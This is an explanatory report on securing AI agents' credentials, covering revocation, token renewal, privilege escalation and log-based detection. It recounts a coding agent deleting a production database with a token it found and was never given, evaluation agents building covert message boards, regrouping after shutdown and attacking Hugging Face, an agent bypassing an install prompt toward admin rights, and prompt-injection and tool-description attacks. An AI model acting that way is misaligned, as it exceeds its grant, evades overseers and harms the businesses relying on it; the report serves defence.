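A security team that sees a success response has evidence of C2. To test how much that response proves, the researchers set up 16 cloud servers, including eight gateways that controlled access to a file store and a database. Keycloak, an open-source login server, sent CAEP revocation events to two receivers, and each receiver forwarded them to four gateways. The researchers then blocked the second receiver's connection to its gateways, so it could still acknowledge and store every event but not forward any.

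The researchers replayed 225 calls after each revocation. The four gateways that had missed the event handled 112 of them, and all 112 took effect. The same thing happened in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a separately built copy of the system. When the events reached every gateway, no call took effect. The failure share of just under half results from how the researchers divided the calls among the gateways, so it doesn't measure how often real revocations fail. But the test does show that the sender can receive a success response while half of its gateways still accept the revoked authority.

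In another experiment, an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini chose its own calls. It worked through ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition, and the researchers revoked its access after its first call. With normal delivery, the gateways denied all 31 later calls. When the receiver stored the revocation event but the gateways never got it, the gateways allowed 344 later calls, which produced 145 effects. The propagation delay P in the bound on damage after an alarm therefore has to run until the last gateway refuses calls. A company that measures P only up to the acknowledgement will underestimate the delay.

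The researchers' monitor marks a revocation complete only when it has a receipt from every gateway, a result for every expected call and no recorded effect by the end of the period. They compared it with simpler rules on eight fault cases they had designed themselves. A rule that counted a revocation as complete once the receiver had stored it was wrong seven times, and a rule that relied on receipts from the gateways was wrong five times. The monitor never wrongly marked a revocation complete. However, it checks only the gateways, calls and period on its list, so a gateway left off the list could still be open.

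### Agents that have already read the output

A company can revoke an agent completely and still see further harm if other agents have read its output. Suppose the invoice agent accepts false bank details and writes them to a shared vendor file, and the contracts agent then uses them in a new contract. Root-scoped quiescence for the invoice agent's authority wouldn't prevent this, because the contracts agent is acting under its own authority.

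In *AIRLOCK*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) measured how far such errors had spread by the time an alarm went off. In their tests, 76 harmful actions were still preventable then, but agents had issued only one of them. Cancelling queued calls would have missed the other 75, which agents issued later.

One test of AIRLOCK used a smart-home assistant that had read a faulty schedule from a planning agent. When the schedule was blocked at its source after the assistant had read it, the assistant still sent 13 faulty commands to a lamp, the same number as with no intervention. Stopping the whole team of agents prevented the commands but also shut down the assistant. AIRLOCK records which agent read which output and blocks only the actions that the bad data can influence. It stopped all the faulty lamp commands after the alarm and let an unrelated agent keep controlling two other devices.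 Like SoundGate, it requires agents to send all their data and actions through software that keeps the record, so it would miss a file that two agents shared some other way.

Stopping agents also failed to end the activity in a real incident in July 2026. Zhan and colleagues report that agents in OpenAI's internal security evaluations used credentials they legitimately held to turn a shared software repository into a message board. Halting the experiments and wiping the repository didn't end the exchanges, because newly started agents built another board within two days. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

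### Before treating a session as over

At the end of an ordinary task, OpenAI advises companies to expire temporary authority and review any lasting effects. During an incident, the company should also verify that it has contained work passed to other systems. For the invoice agent, an operator would need to check the following:

1. The authorization server refuses to issue anything more. An attempt to renew the refresh token or exchange the task token should fail.
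2. Every enforcement point refuses the old authority. A receipt from each one is better evidence than an acknowledgement from the system that forwards the events, and a harmless test call is better still.
3. No tool is still running. If the run included blocking tools, the operator should end the process that holds their threads or confirm that a gate will refuse their actions.
4. Tokens passed to other agents have expired or no longer work. The operator needs a record of who received them.
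5. Nothing from the session remains in a queue, schedule or webhook, or else the system that would act on it refuses the job.
6. Every reservation and accepted call has a known outcome. If the accounting system accepted a false payment before the cut-off, reversing it is a separate job that needs its own authority.
7. The operator knows which agents read the invoice agent's output after the compromise and has held back any actions based on it.

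If a supplier's system can't answer one of these questions, the operator should keep the incident open and phone the supplier.

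## Whether long tasks can run on short sessions

Timeouts also end the sessions of agents that are working properly. The risk of token theft is a reason to limit sessions to minutes. At 5 calls a second, a thief who copies a new token can make 1,500 calls if it lasts five minutes and 216,000 if it lasts twelve hours. But some tasks take much longer. South describes an agent that spends days or weeks preparing for a new employee, ordering hardware, creating a record in the personnel system and enrolling the person in benefits. The manager who started the task will have logged out many times before the agent finishes. South calls short-lived tokens bound to a user's session "fundamentally incompatible" with this pattern.

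Some agents have no end date. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, always-on agents that pursue a user's goals across several applications. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*, they run on their own cloud computers, so they can keep working after the user closes the laptop.

### How long agents run

Tokens expire by the clock, but many published figures about long tasks don't measure running time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured in the hours a person would need. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites a METR estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and notes that this measures difficulty. The model may finish such a task in far less time than a person would.

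OpenAI's task figures also measure how long a person would take, not how long the agent runs, so an administrator can't use them to set a token lifetime. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that in May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual users gave Codex, the company's coding agent, at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. A language model estimated those hours, and OpenAI treats them as a rough guide. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without help.

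Anthropic timed turns in its coding agent, Claude Code, from the moment Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds, well within the lifetime of a five-minute token. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis of separate Claude Code data by the newsletter jellyfishresearch, found that the top 0.1% of agents ran for more than an hour. Anthropic's figures cover only interactive use, in which someone has typed a request and may be waiting for the answer. A scheduled overnight invoice run could last much longer.

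OpenAI publishes daily totals for each person instead. According to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026, and employees at the 99th percentile recently ran about 71 hours of agent turns a day, which requires several agents running at once. The totals have since grown. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives 5.7 eight-hour "agent workdays" per OpenAI researcher per day, or 45.6 hours. Four agents running for 11.4 hours each would produce that total, but so would 500 turns of about five and a half minutes.

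These totals matter because one employee's login may support many sessions at once. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents simultaneously. Running agents in parallel is less common at other companies. In the June data, about 67% of users with organisational accounts never ran two agents at the same time during the week studied.

Most coding turns would finish before a five-minute token expired, but in the experiments in *Is this machine playing?* (2026), coding agents worked on their own for tens of hours. Short sessions therefore conflict with the work of only a small share of agents, though these are likely the ones people watch least.

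### Renewing the clerk's access

The simplest solution is for the runtime to keep using its refresh token to get new access tokens. The authorization server approves or rejects each request, but by default it checks only the credentials, not whether anyone still wants the work done.

The run also stays tied to the clerk's authority. If the company applied NIST's session limits for people, a twelve-hour run would fit within the 24 hours recommended at level 2 and use up all 12 hours allowed at level 3. The onboarding agent would exceed the level 3 limit on its first day and the level 2 limit on its second, and someone would have to log in again to keep it going.

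### Giving the agent its own identity

A company can instead give the agent an identity separate from the clerk's session. SPIFFE is a standard format for software identities, and SPIRE is a system that issues them. SPIRE checks that the software is running where the company expects, gives it a short-lived identity document, and replaces the document automatically. Services can then verify the agent without a password or a permanent API key, and the agent keeps working after the clerk logs out.

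In this arrangement, the company's infrastructure decides whether to grant each renewal. It checks the software and the machine, as Kasselman and colleagues' IETF draft also suggests, but not the clerk or the task. If the clerk leaves the company, her account closes, but the agent's identity stays valid unless somebody has linked the two.

South recommends a durable delegated identity for long tasks but warns about it. An intruder who takes over the onboarding agent could act in the personnel and IT systems for weeks. Revoking one token would leave the agent's registration and trust relationships in place, so the company needs to be able to delete the identity from every connected system at once. SPIFFE also depends on control of the machines, so a supplier that can't inspect the company's servers has less reason to trust an identity based on that inspection.

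### Saving the work and starting again

A long task doesn't have to run in one session. The orchestrating software in *Is this machine playing?* reset each agent every hour. Five minutes before each reset, it prompted the agent to update its memory files, and the next session started with those files. The resets were meant to improve reliability, because agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, even though the software summarised long conversations to save space. Short sessions may therefore improve an agent's work as well as its security.

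The reset ended the conversation and did not involve credentials, but a company could decide again at that point whether to admit the agent. A scheduler or a person would make that decision and could check anything they would check before a first session. The experiment had no such check. Whenever the model indicated that it was finished, the software automatically prompted it to continue. Under that setup, an invoice agent that had matched its last invoice would keep working with an empty grant.

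Saved notes can also carry an attack into the next session. If the agent writes a supplier's false bank details into its memory file, it will read them back in after a reset clears them from the conversation. The invoice agent could instead save a fixed record containing only each invoice's number and status. In the next session, the agent would read from the record that invoice 17 is done and would take the bank details from the vendor records again.

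### Asking someone who is away

Sometimes the agent needs a permission that only a person can give, and that person is asleep. For example, the invoice agent might find an invoice at 02:40 from a supplier who isn't on the approved list. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard, lets the runtime request approval without a browser or an open session on the user's side.

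1. The runtime asks the authorization server for approval and includes a short message describing the payment.
2. The server sends a prompt to the finance manager's phone. The agent carries on with other invoices.
3. The runtime finds out the answer in one of three ways: it asks the server at intervals, the server tells it that a decision is ready, or the server sends the result directly.
4. The manager approves at 07:15.

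Here a manager decides whether to approve the payment, based only on what the prompt shows her. If a steered agent wrote the prompt, it could describe a false payment as routine. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a design paper from the identity company ChainIT, proposes showing her the details of the transaction. The system calculates a hash from the payer, payee, amount and other fields, and her approval applies only to that hash. If someone changes the bank account afterwards, the hash changes and she has to approve the payment again. Her approval also doesn't change the agent's standing grant, so a payment to the next unknown supplier needs a new approval.

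If the run ended at 06:00, the approval arrives after the agent's access has closed. The server could open a short session for that one payment, but it should first check whether anything has changed since 02:40. Blackburn and colleagues repeat their policy and status checks after approval for this reason.

A company can also reduce what the agent may do while its user is away. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that starts working on its own once its user has been absent for more than 30 minutes, when an idle timeout would instead end access. The agent's policy allowed inspection, reports, new tools and reversible maintenance, and excluded payments, publication and destructive changes. The paper's overnight session demonstrated what the agent could do but did not test it against attackers, and a company would want to enforce such limits outside the model.

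### A policy for a twelve-hour run

Suppose the invoice agent has a backlog that takes from 18:00 to 06:00 to clear, and the company uses ten-minute tokens. The server issues the first token at 18:00. The runtime then requests a new one every ten minutes until 06:00, making 72 requests. The server can grant the first 71, but it refuses the last because the task token sets an absolute limit of twelve hours.

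At each renewal, the server makes four checks:

| Check | Where the server looks | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| The task is still open | Task record | Refuse; the runtime saves its progress and stops |
| The owner still works for the company | Personnel directory | Refuse until another employee takes over the task |
| There is no risk alert | Current risk level from monitoring | Refuse and revoke the token still in use |
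| The grant is unchanged | Current permissions, compared with those recorded at 18:00 | Issue a token only for permissions on both lists |

The fourth check limits each new token to permissions that are in both the original grant and the current one, G(start) ∩ G(now). If the company has removed a permission since 18:00, the agent loses it at the next renewal, but the agent doesn't automatically receive permissions added since then. The four checks add 284 lookups over the 71 renewals, in a run of 216,000 calls.

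Suppose that at 20:03 the finance manager cancels the task after noticing that the company has already paid half of these invoices. The cancellation closes the task record, but no revocation signal reaches the accounting system.

| Arrangement | Access ends | Calls after the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute tokens with checks | 20:10 | 2,100 |
| Ten-minute tokens, renewed without checks | 06:00 | 179,100 |
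| One twelve-hour token | 06:00 | 179,100 |

If the server renews a ten-minute token every time without checks, the agent has the same access as it would with a single twelve-hour token. The short lifetime still limits a thief who copied only an access token, but it doesn't stop the agent from continuing after its task is cancelled, its owner leaves or its permissions are reduced. A long task can keep the protection of short tokens as long as the server looks for these changes before each renewal and refuses to renew if it finds one.

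The checks need up-to-date data. If the personnel directory is updated once a day, a clerk who left at noon may still count as employed at every renewal that night. The checks also miss a steered agent if nobody has noticed the steering. When an agent proposes payments to a false bank account, its task is still open, its owner is still employed, no alert has been raised and its grant is unchanged, so the server renews its token 71 times.

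### Interrupted work

Every renewal is another opportunity for something to go wrong. Let p be the chance that the server wrongly refuses a renewal, for example because the directory is down. If the failures are independent, the chance of interrupting a run with n renewals at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each renewal has a 0.1% chance of failing, a task that needs 71 renewals has about a 7% chance of at least one failure. At a 1% failure rate per renewal, that rises to 51%. One-hour tokens would need only 11 renewals, which lowers the 51% to about 10%. The runtime can reduce the risk by renewing a few minutes early and retrying if a renewal fails. If the agent also saves its progress, a stop at 03:00 delays the remaining invoices but loses none of the earlier work.

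Agents already stop to ask for access. By Anthropic's count, 12% of the times Claude Code stopped on its own, it was asking for missing credentials, tokens or access. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A planned pause might disrupt such tasks little if it comes when somebody would have stepped in anyway.

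### Approval fatigue

If the company required the clerk to approve each renewal, she would get 71 prompts overnight. She would either sleep through them, which would halt the run, or learn to press "approve" without reading. South gives a daytime example in which one instruction to shift an advertising budget leads to hundreds of calls within seconds. Asking a person to approve each call would produce the reflexive approvals behind the 93% acceptance rate that Parkinson and colleagues cite.

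Restricting prompts to serious actions can still leave the clerk with frequent interruptions. In Anthropic's automated classification, only 0.8% of tool calls on its public interface appeared irreversible. If the same share applied to the invoice agent's 216,000 calls, the clerk would still receive 1,728 prompts, one every 25 seconds.

Anthropic argues that people can oversee an agent well without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. Its data fit this view. New Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for newer users. They seem to have switched from approving actions to watching the agent. This works for a programmer at a screen, but nobody is watching the invoice agent at 03:00, so someone has to write down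 in advance when to intervene.

South suggests fixed policies, such as a spending limit, for routine actions, with a prompt only when a request looks unusual. In Blackburn and colleagues' example, an agent may pay approved cloud suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. It pays a $3,800 invoice without asking anyone, but a $50,000 proposal to a new supplier goes to people authorized to approve it.

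### Checking when an action depends on it

Blackburn and colleagues also argue that a system should check freshness "at the reliance event", the moment when somebody depends on the answer, rather than on a schedule. A token issued at 20:00 shows that the task was open at 20:00. If the agent proposes a payment at 20:09, the accounting system relies on information that is nine minutes old. If the agent proposes nothing until 20:30, the checks at 20:10 and 20:20 protect no payment.

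The design uses two kinds of credential. A session credential lasts minutes to hours and lets the agent read and propose, but can never authorise a payment. Each payment needs its own single-use credential, valid for seconds to minutes, which the system issues after a new set of checks. Session length therefore matters much less for payments, because even a stolen twelve-hour session is not enough to move money.

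The system doesn't have to fetch everything anew each time. It accepts stored status information if

age of the information ≤ min(limit for this level of risk, limit in the company's policy).

For a routine payment to a known supplier, the company might accept information up to ten minutes old. A new payee or a changed bank account requires a live check. Suppose the invoice agent makes 4,320 payment proposals overnight, one for every 50 calls, and one in 100 proposals involves a new payee or a changed account. The system then makes about 43 live checks that night.

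But the manager's cancellation at 20:03 affects routine payments too. Under the ten-minute allowance, the system could keep accepting them until 20:10, just as it would if it checked only at renewal. If it ran a live check on every proposal, it would refuse the next one about ten seconds after the cancellation, but the run would need 4,320 lookups and depend on the status service all night.

Checking only payments would also leave reading uncovered, so a thief could copy the company's prices without triggering a check. Blackburn and colleagues count session renewal as a reliance event, so their design also keeps some time-based checks. Their paper reports no measurements, and ChainIT has a commercial interest in the design. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that the design can't prevent misuse by a compromised agent that still controls its legitimate key, or stop a manager from approving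 a fraudulent invoice she believes is real.

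## How agents come to hold privileges they were not granted

When the authorization server renews the invoice agent's token, it can compare the agent's current permissions with those it recorded at the start of the run. But if the agent has picked up another program's token from a file, the server has no record of that and keeps renewing the agent's own token. A coding agent found such a token at PocketOS in April 2026, and both companies involved have described what happened next.

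### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its database with Railway, the hosting company whose customers lost their AI keys six months later. On 24 April 2026, the date in the AI Incident Database, the coding agent Cursor was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. Cursor was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives the founder's account:

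1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an API token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single command with the token, and Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database. This took nine seconds.

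When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one fits the command, which contained the volume's ID and did not mention an environment.

The volume's backups disappeared as well, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

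PocketOS got its data back after about three days in which its customers worked without it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's post of 27 April, in which he says that Railway's chief executive had just told him of the recovery. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer sets up its own. The deletion had cascaded to the customer's backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard.

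Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether customers could limit what a Railway token gave access to. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that every one is "effectively root". Abdelwahab writes that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but that PocketOS's token covered the whole account, the broadest option. He concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the difference obvious.

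Both may be partly right. As Abdelwahab describes them, these tokens differ in which projects they reach but not in what they are allowed to do there. Only the OAuth option, which Railway designed for outside applications, has more detailed permissions. A token limited to staging could not have deleted a production volume. But if PocketOS needed the token for its live domains, it would have chosen the production environment, and the token might still have deleted the volume.

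### The agent's choice, the token and the missing delay

Some people blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. He answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* criticises PocketOS for storing the token where it did. Crane's reply accurately describes what he intended, but an agent can use any token it can read. C, the set of everything an agent's credentials permit, therefore has to cover every credential the agent can reach.

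The agent chose to delete a volume when it could have reported the mismatch and stopped. Its instructions included a rule, which it quoted afterwards, against running destructive commands in git, the program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them. The deletion went through Railway's API, so the rule, read literally, did not cover it. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are only advice, and that enforcement belongs in the gateway, the token system and the code that carries out deletions. A more careful model would make such choices less often, but Crane was already paying for the one he considered the best on sale.

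That choice led to a deletion because the token's permissions were so broad. If the token had allowed only changes to domains, Railway would have refused the command. An expiry date might also have blocked it, since Abdelwahab calls the token long-lived, but neither account gives the token's age.

Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to the API. Crane wanted further safeguards, such as a confirmation by text message that an agent could not complete by itself. The undo period would have been enough in his case, because he noticed the loss and contacted Railway within ten minutes. An undo period would not help against an agent that copies data, because copying can't be undone.

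Correcting any one of these faults would have kept the database recoverable, but each correction protects against different future events. Better agent behavior would not stop a thief who finds the same token. A narrower token would at least prevent both the agent and the thief from deleting storage. The delay would protect against any deletion through the API, including one by an employee who types the wrong ID.

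Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens for the projects a customer selects and offers a fixed set of tools. His claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. The PocketOS agent called the API directly with a token from a file, and an agent connected to the MCP server could do the same if a similar file were on the machine.

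### OWASP's category

Identity and privilege abuse is the third entry (ASI03) in the December 2025 list of security risks for agents from OWASP, a non-profit known for ranking software security risks (OWASP, 2025). Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders, describes it in the presentation *Agentic Security* as an agent inheriting more authority than it should have. Cached credentials, inherited roles and unintended delegation can all cause this.

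The PocketOS token fits ASI03 well, but the agent's choice is closer to the tenth entry, rogue agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) uses an incident at Replit as its example of that entry, in which a coding agent also deleted a production database without being told to. None of the ten titles mentions the missing delay, a weakness in Railway's API that would have existed without any agents. A company that reviewed the incident using only the list could overlook the fault that was easiest to fix.

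Agents acquire excess privileges in other ways too, and OWASP spreads these over several entries.

### Credentials within reach

Many coding agents can run commands on a developer's computer. A command can usually read any file that the developer can read, as well as environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a program. Developers keep API keys in both places. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites research showing that MCP servers also often have broad access to the machine they run on. When a call fails for lack of permission, the model may treat the failure as an obstacle to its task and look for a credential that works.

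The evidence is split between the developer's machine and the service. The machine may have a record of the agent opening the file. The service has a record of a successful call with a valid token, which identifies whoever created it. At PocketOS, Railway could see that the domain token had deleted a volume, but it handled the request just as it would have handled one from a deployment script.

### Permissions inherited at launch

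An agent that runs under a user's login or its host application's identity has all the permissions of that login or identity from the first call. Velida's *Preventing Identity and Privilege Abuse in AI Agents* describes this problem in Biotrackr, a health-tracking application with a chat agent. The agent needs health data and its own chat history. If it shared the application's identity, it could also reach the store of secret keys, the software images, the logs and the configuration.

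Velida therefore gave the agent its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's login system. This also distinguishes the agent from the application in the logs, because Entra labels the agent's own sign-ins as agent activity. Under a shared identity, the same name appears whichever of them made a call. The agent still has excess privileges, since its database role permits more kinds of operation than any single chat needs and lasts until somebody removes it.

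### Requests from people with fewer rights

Suppose the whole finance department can chat with the invoice agent, which uses one credential for everybody. A trainee who isn't allowed to see supplier prices asks what the company last paid for steel, and the agent looks it up and answers. The accounting system allowed the lookup because it checked the agent's permissions and had no information about the trainee. The agent acted as a confused deputy, even though nobody planted text or stole a token.

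The sets need one addition to describe this. Let U be the privileges of the person who makes the request. The trainee can't authorise what she isn't allowed to do herself, so the grant for her request can contain only privileges that she and the agent both have:

G ⊆ C ∩ U.

An invoice agent's credentials allow it to read supplier prices, but the trainee using it isn't permitted to see them, so the read is outside the privileges the agent was granted. The accounting system's log still shows an ordinary read by the invoice agent, and the trainee's name appears only in the chat transcript. If the runtime requests a token that names her as the subject, the accounting system can check her permissions itself.

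### Planted instructions

Prompt injection can misdirect an agent without changing its credentials. Sotiropoulos gives an example based on EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An outsider sends an email containing hidden instructions, and an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread. Copilot follows the instructions and sends earlier messages and attachments to the outsider, using the employee's own permissions to read and send mail.

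Surapani and colleagues treat this as a way around authorisation. They distinguish a graph of who passed authority to whom from a graph of where each piece of text came from and where it may go. A mailbox appears in both, because the agent has permission to read it and strangers can write to it. A mail system that checks only the first graph will allow Copilot to send the message, because only the second shows that a stranger's email prompted it.

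The mail log contains a normal read followed by a normal send. An unfamiliar recipient is weak evidence because employees write to new addresses every day. The agent's record of what it read before it acted is better evidence, if the runtime keeps one.

### Authority passed between agents

An agent can pass on a token unintentionally. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, a coding assistant holds a powerful GitHub token for managing repository settings, and leaks it when handing part of a task to a coordinating agent with fewer privileges. An attacker then sends a request that gets the coordinating agent to make a private repository public using the token. If the two agents run on different machines, GitHub's log shows a known token being used from a new address. A token bound to the assistant's private key would not have worked on the coordinating agent's machine.

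Sometimes one agent passes another a request but no privileges. In a training example by the security company Snyk, an agent for charts forwards a user's message to OpsBot, which manages cloud infrastructure. OpsBot accepts the message because another agent sent it. OpsBot still has credentials in its memory from an earlier job, and the user accesses them through the same conversation. Ending OpsBot's session after that job would have helped only if the runtime had also cleared the memory. OWASP's guidance, as Velida quotes it, recommends wiping an agent's state between tasks.

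A sub-agent can also pass a request to its parent agent in a reply. Cloud Security Alliance's *Control the Chain, Secure the System* describes a November 2025 vulnerability in which a sub-agent embeds a stock trade in a routine response, and the parent agent executes it without prompting anyone. In a September 2025 vulnerability, one agent rewrites another's configuration mid-task. Attackers can also introduce agents of their own. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* describes an attacker registering a fake agent under a name like "Admin Helper" so that other agents trust it.

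In all three cases, the agent that finally acts uses its own permissions, and the service's log contains nothing unusual. Investigators have to examine the messages between the agents.

### New tools and changed descriptions

The number of tools available to agents is growing. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public MCP repositories, with a growing share that act on other systems. A model learns about a tool from a short description of what it does and what information to supply. The operator of an MCP server can add tools or edit descriptions after a company has connected to the server.

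Suppose the invoice agent uses an outside server to look up vendors, and the server's operator adds a tool that updates vendor records. The server has its own credential for the vendor database, so the agent can now change bank details even though its own token hasn't changed. The company's access review would show no new privileges under the agent's name.

A changed tool description can do harm even when no tool is added. If the lookup tool's description now includes an instruction to send the full vendor list "for verification", the agent may send that list to the server's operator with every lookup. The log still shows the same tool name. Tool output can also lead an agent to take harmful actions. In Sotiropoulos's example, a GitHub tool returns text that suggests further steps, and the agent carries them out with its own credentials. OWASP classifies these attacks as supply chain vulnerabilities.

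A company can detect a changed tool description by storing a hash of the approved version and checking the current one against it whenever the agent connects. Sotiropoulos recommends pinned versions and signed manifests, which let the agent's software reject a tool that differs from the approved one. These measures do not cover the text a tool returns, which differs from call to call.

### Permissions that accumulate

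An agent's permissions can also grow through decisions that were each reasonable. The invoice agent starts with three privileges. In March an administrator lets it edit vendor records for a week-long clean-up, and in June it gets access to contracts for an audit. If nobody removes either permission, by autumn C contains five privileges while G still contains three. Following MCP's advice to keep earlier scopes when requesting new ones has the same effect within a single task. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, 97% of non-human identities (accounts for programs) have excessive privileges.

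The administrative log contains both approvals, and each looks correct. A reviewer can find the excess by comparing the agent's permissions with its calls over a period such as the past 90 days and listing the permissions it hasn't used. The list will include some that the company still needs, such as one for closing the accounts at year-end.

OWASP's guidance, as Velida quotes it, recommends limiting each permission by purpose and duration and revoking it automatically when it is idle. Biotrackr doesn't do this yet. Velida suggests disabling its agent after some hours without a tool call and enabling it again when the next message arrives. This would protect a dormant agent, but the next message would restore every permission, including those nobody needs any more. A separate idle timer for each permission would revoke the ones that go unused.

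### Flaws in the software

A flaw in the runtime, a gateway or a service can let an agent do things that none of its credentials permit. Sotiropoulos describes a demonstration in which Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, visited a web page that told it to download and run a script. The agent was running in a container, which is supposed to isolate a program from the rest of the machine, but the script exploited configuration mistakes to escape and run commands on the host. OWASP lists this as unexpected code execution. Agents can also do this without an outsider's instructions, as agents in OpenAI's security evaluations did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

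Because the agent bypasses the usual check, the service may log no authorised call that matches the effect. Evidence is more likely to appear on the host, as a new process, a changed file or an unexpected network connection.

### Escalations that look normal in the log

The following table compares each route with the grant, G. OWASP has no separate entry for accumulated permissions, and the closest is ASI03.

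| Route | OWASP entry | Outside G? | What the service logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential in a file | Identity and privilege abuse | Yes | Valid token, perhaps with an action new to it |
| Permissions inherited at launch | Identity and privilege abuse | Yes | Normal call in the name of the user or application |
| Request from someone with fewer rights | Identity and privilege abuse | Yes, for that person's request | Normal call by the agent |
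| Planted instructions | Agent goal hijack | Sometimes; otherwise a scope violation | Normal call by the agent |
| Authority from another agent | Identity and privilege abuse; insecure inter-agent communication | Yes if a token moves; a request may cause only a scope violation | Familiar token at a new address, or a normal call |
| New or changed tool | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Yes for a new privilege; a changed description may cause only a scope violation | Normal call, often to a familiar tool |
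| Accumulated permissions | Identity and privilege abuse | Yes | Normal call under an approved permission |
| Software flaw | Unexpected code execution | Yes, and outside C | Often no matching call |

Only a software flaw takes the agent outside C. In every other row, some credential within the agent's reach permits the action, so the service accepts the call and logs a success. A security team that looks only at refused calls would miss all of these actions, though it might catch failed attempts the agent made before finding a credential that worked, such as the mismatch at PocketOS.

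Whether an agent that follows planted instructions has escalated its privileges depends on how precisely the company wrote the grant. If Copilot may only read one email thread to summarize it, sending attachments to a stranger is an escalation. If it may read and send all the employee's mail, the same leak is a scope violation, though the mail log contains the same two entries in both cases.

Surapani and colleagues describe each tool call by its credential and action, and also by the chain of people and agents behind it, the target, the arguments, the delegated scope, the session and the origin of the text that prompted the call. An auditor could use the chain to see that a trainee had asked for the steel price, and the origin to trace Copilot's message to an outsider's email. In the PocketOS case, the request Railway received contained a valid token, a permitted operation and a volume ID,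 but nothing to indicate that the agent was supposed to be working on staging.

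## The case for detecting escalation from behaviour and logs

Supporters of detection argue that someone has to watch what agents do with their access, because no company can set exactly the right permissions for every task in advance. An agent can also misuse access it validly holds, as when it tries to renew the document-signing subscription. Revocation depends on monitoring too, since nobody revokes access until an alarm alerts them to a problem.

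Monitoring can also reveal escalations that nobody planned for. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that escalated over nine minutes after reading routine material, with no attacker involved. It tried to install an add-on, but the installer stopped at a prompt that needed an answer. The agent repeated the command with an option that skips the prompt. This installed 107 add-ons and overwrote a registry. The agent then installed software for the whole machine, tried to set up authentication, and finally attempted an installation with administrator rights, which the machine blocked.

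Nothing monitored the agent's shell commands, although a simple program could have reported a failed command followed by a more privileged one. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) assumes that agents escalate only when adversarial input prompts them, and a monitor built on that assumption might not check for this pattern.

### Records that link a payment to a person

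A detector needs records that connect the user, agent, task, credential, action and effect. For the proposal to pay invoice 17, they might contain the following:

| Record | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| User | The finance clerk, by name | Authorization server |
| Agent | Invoice agent, running on server 4 | Login system |
| Task | Match Tuesday's 40 invoices | Task record |
| Credential | Identifier of token K1, but not the token itself | Authorization server and gateway |
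| Action | Propose payment of invoice 17 to vendor 208 | Gateway |
| Effect | Proposal 5531 created | Accounting system |

OpenAI also recommends recording the relevant context, the policy in force, any required approval and the decision to allow or refuse the call. No single log contains all this. A gateway's log shows what the agent attempted, the machine's log shows the state of the software, and the runtime's log can help explain why the agent acted. An investigator can join the records if they all carry the same task identifier. Otherwise she has to match them by time, which is hard when several agents each make 5 calls a second.

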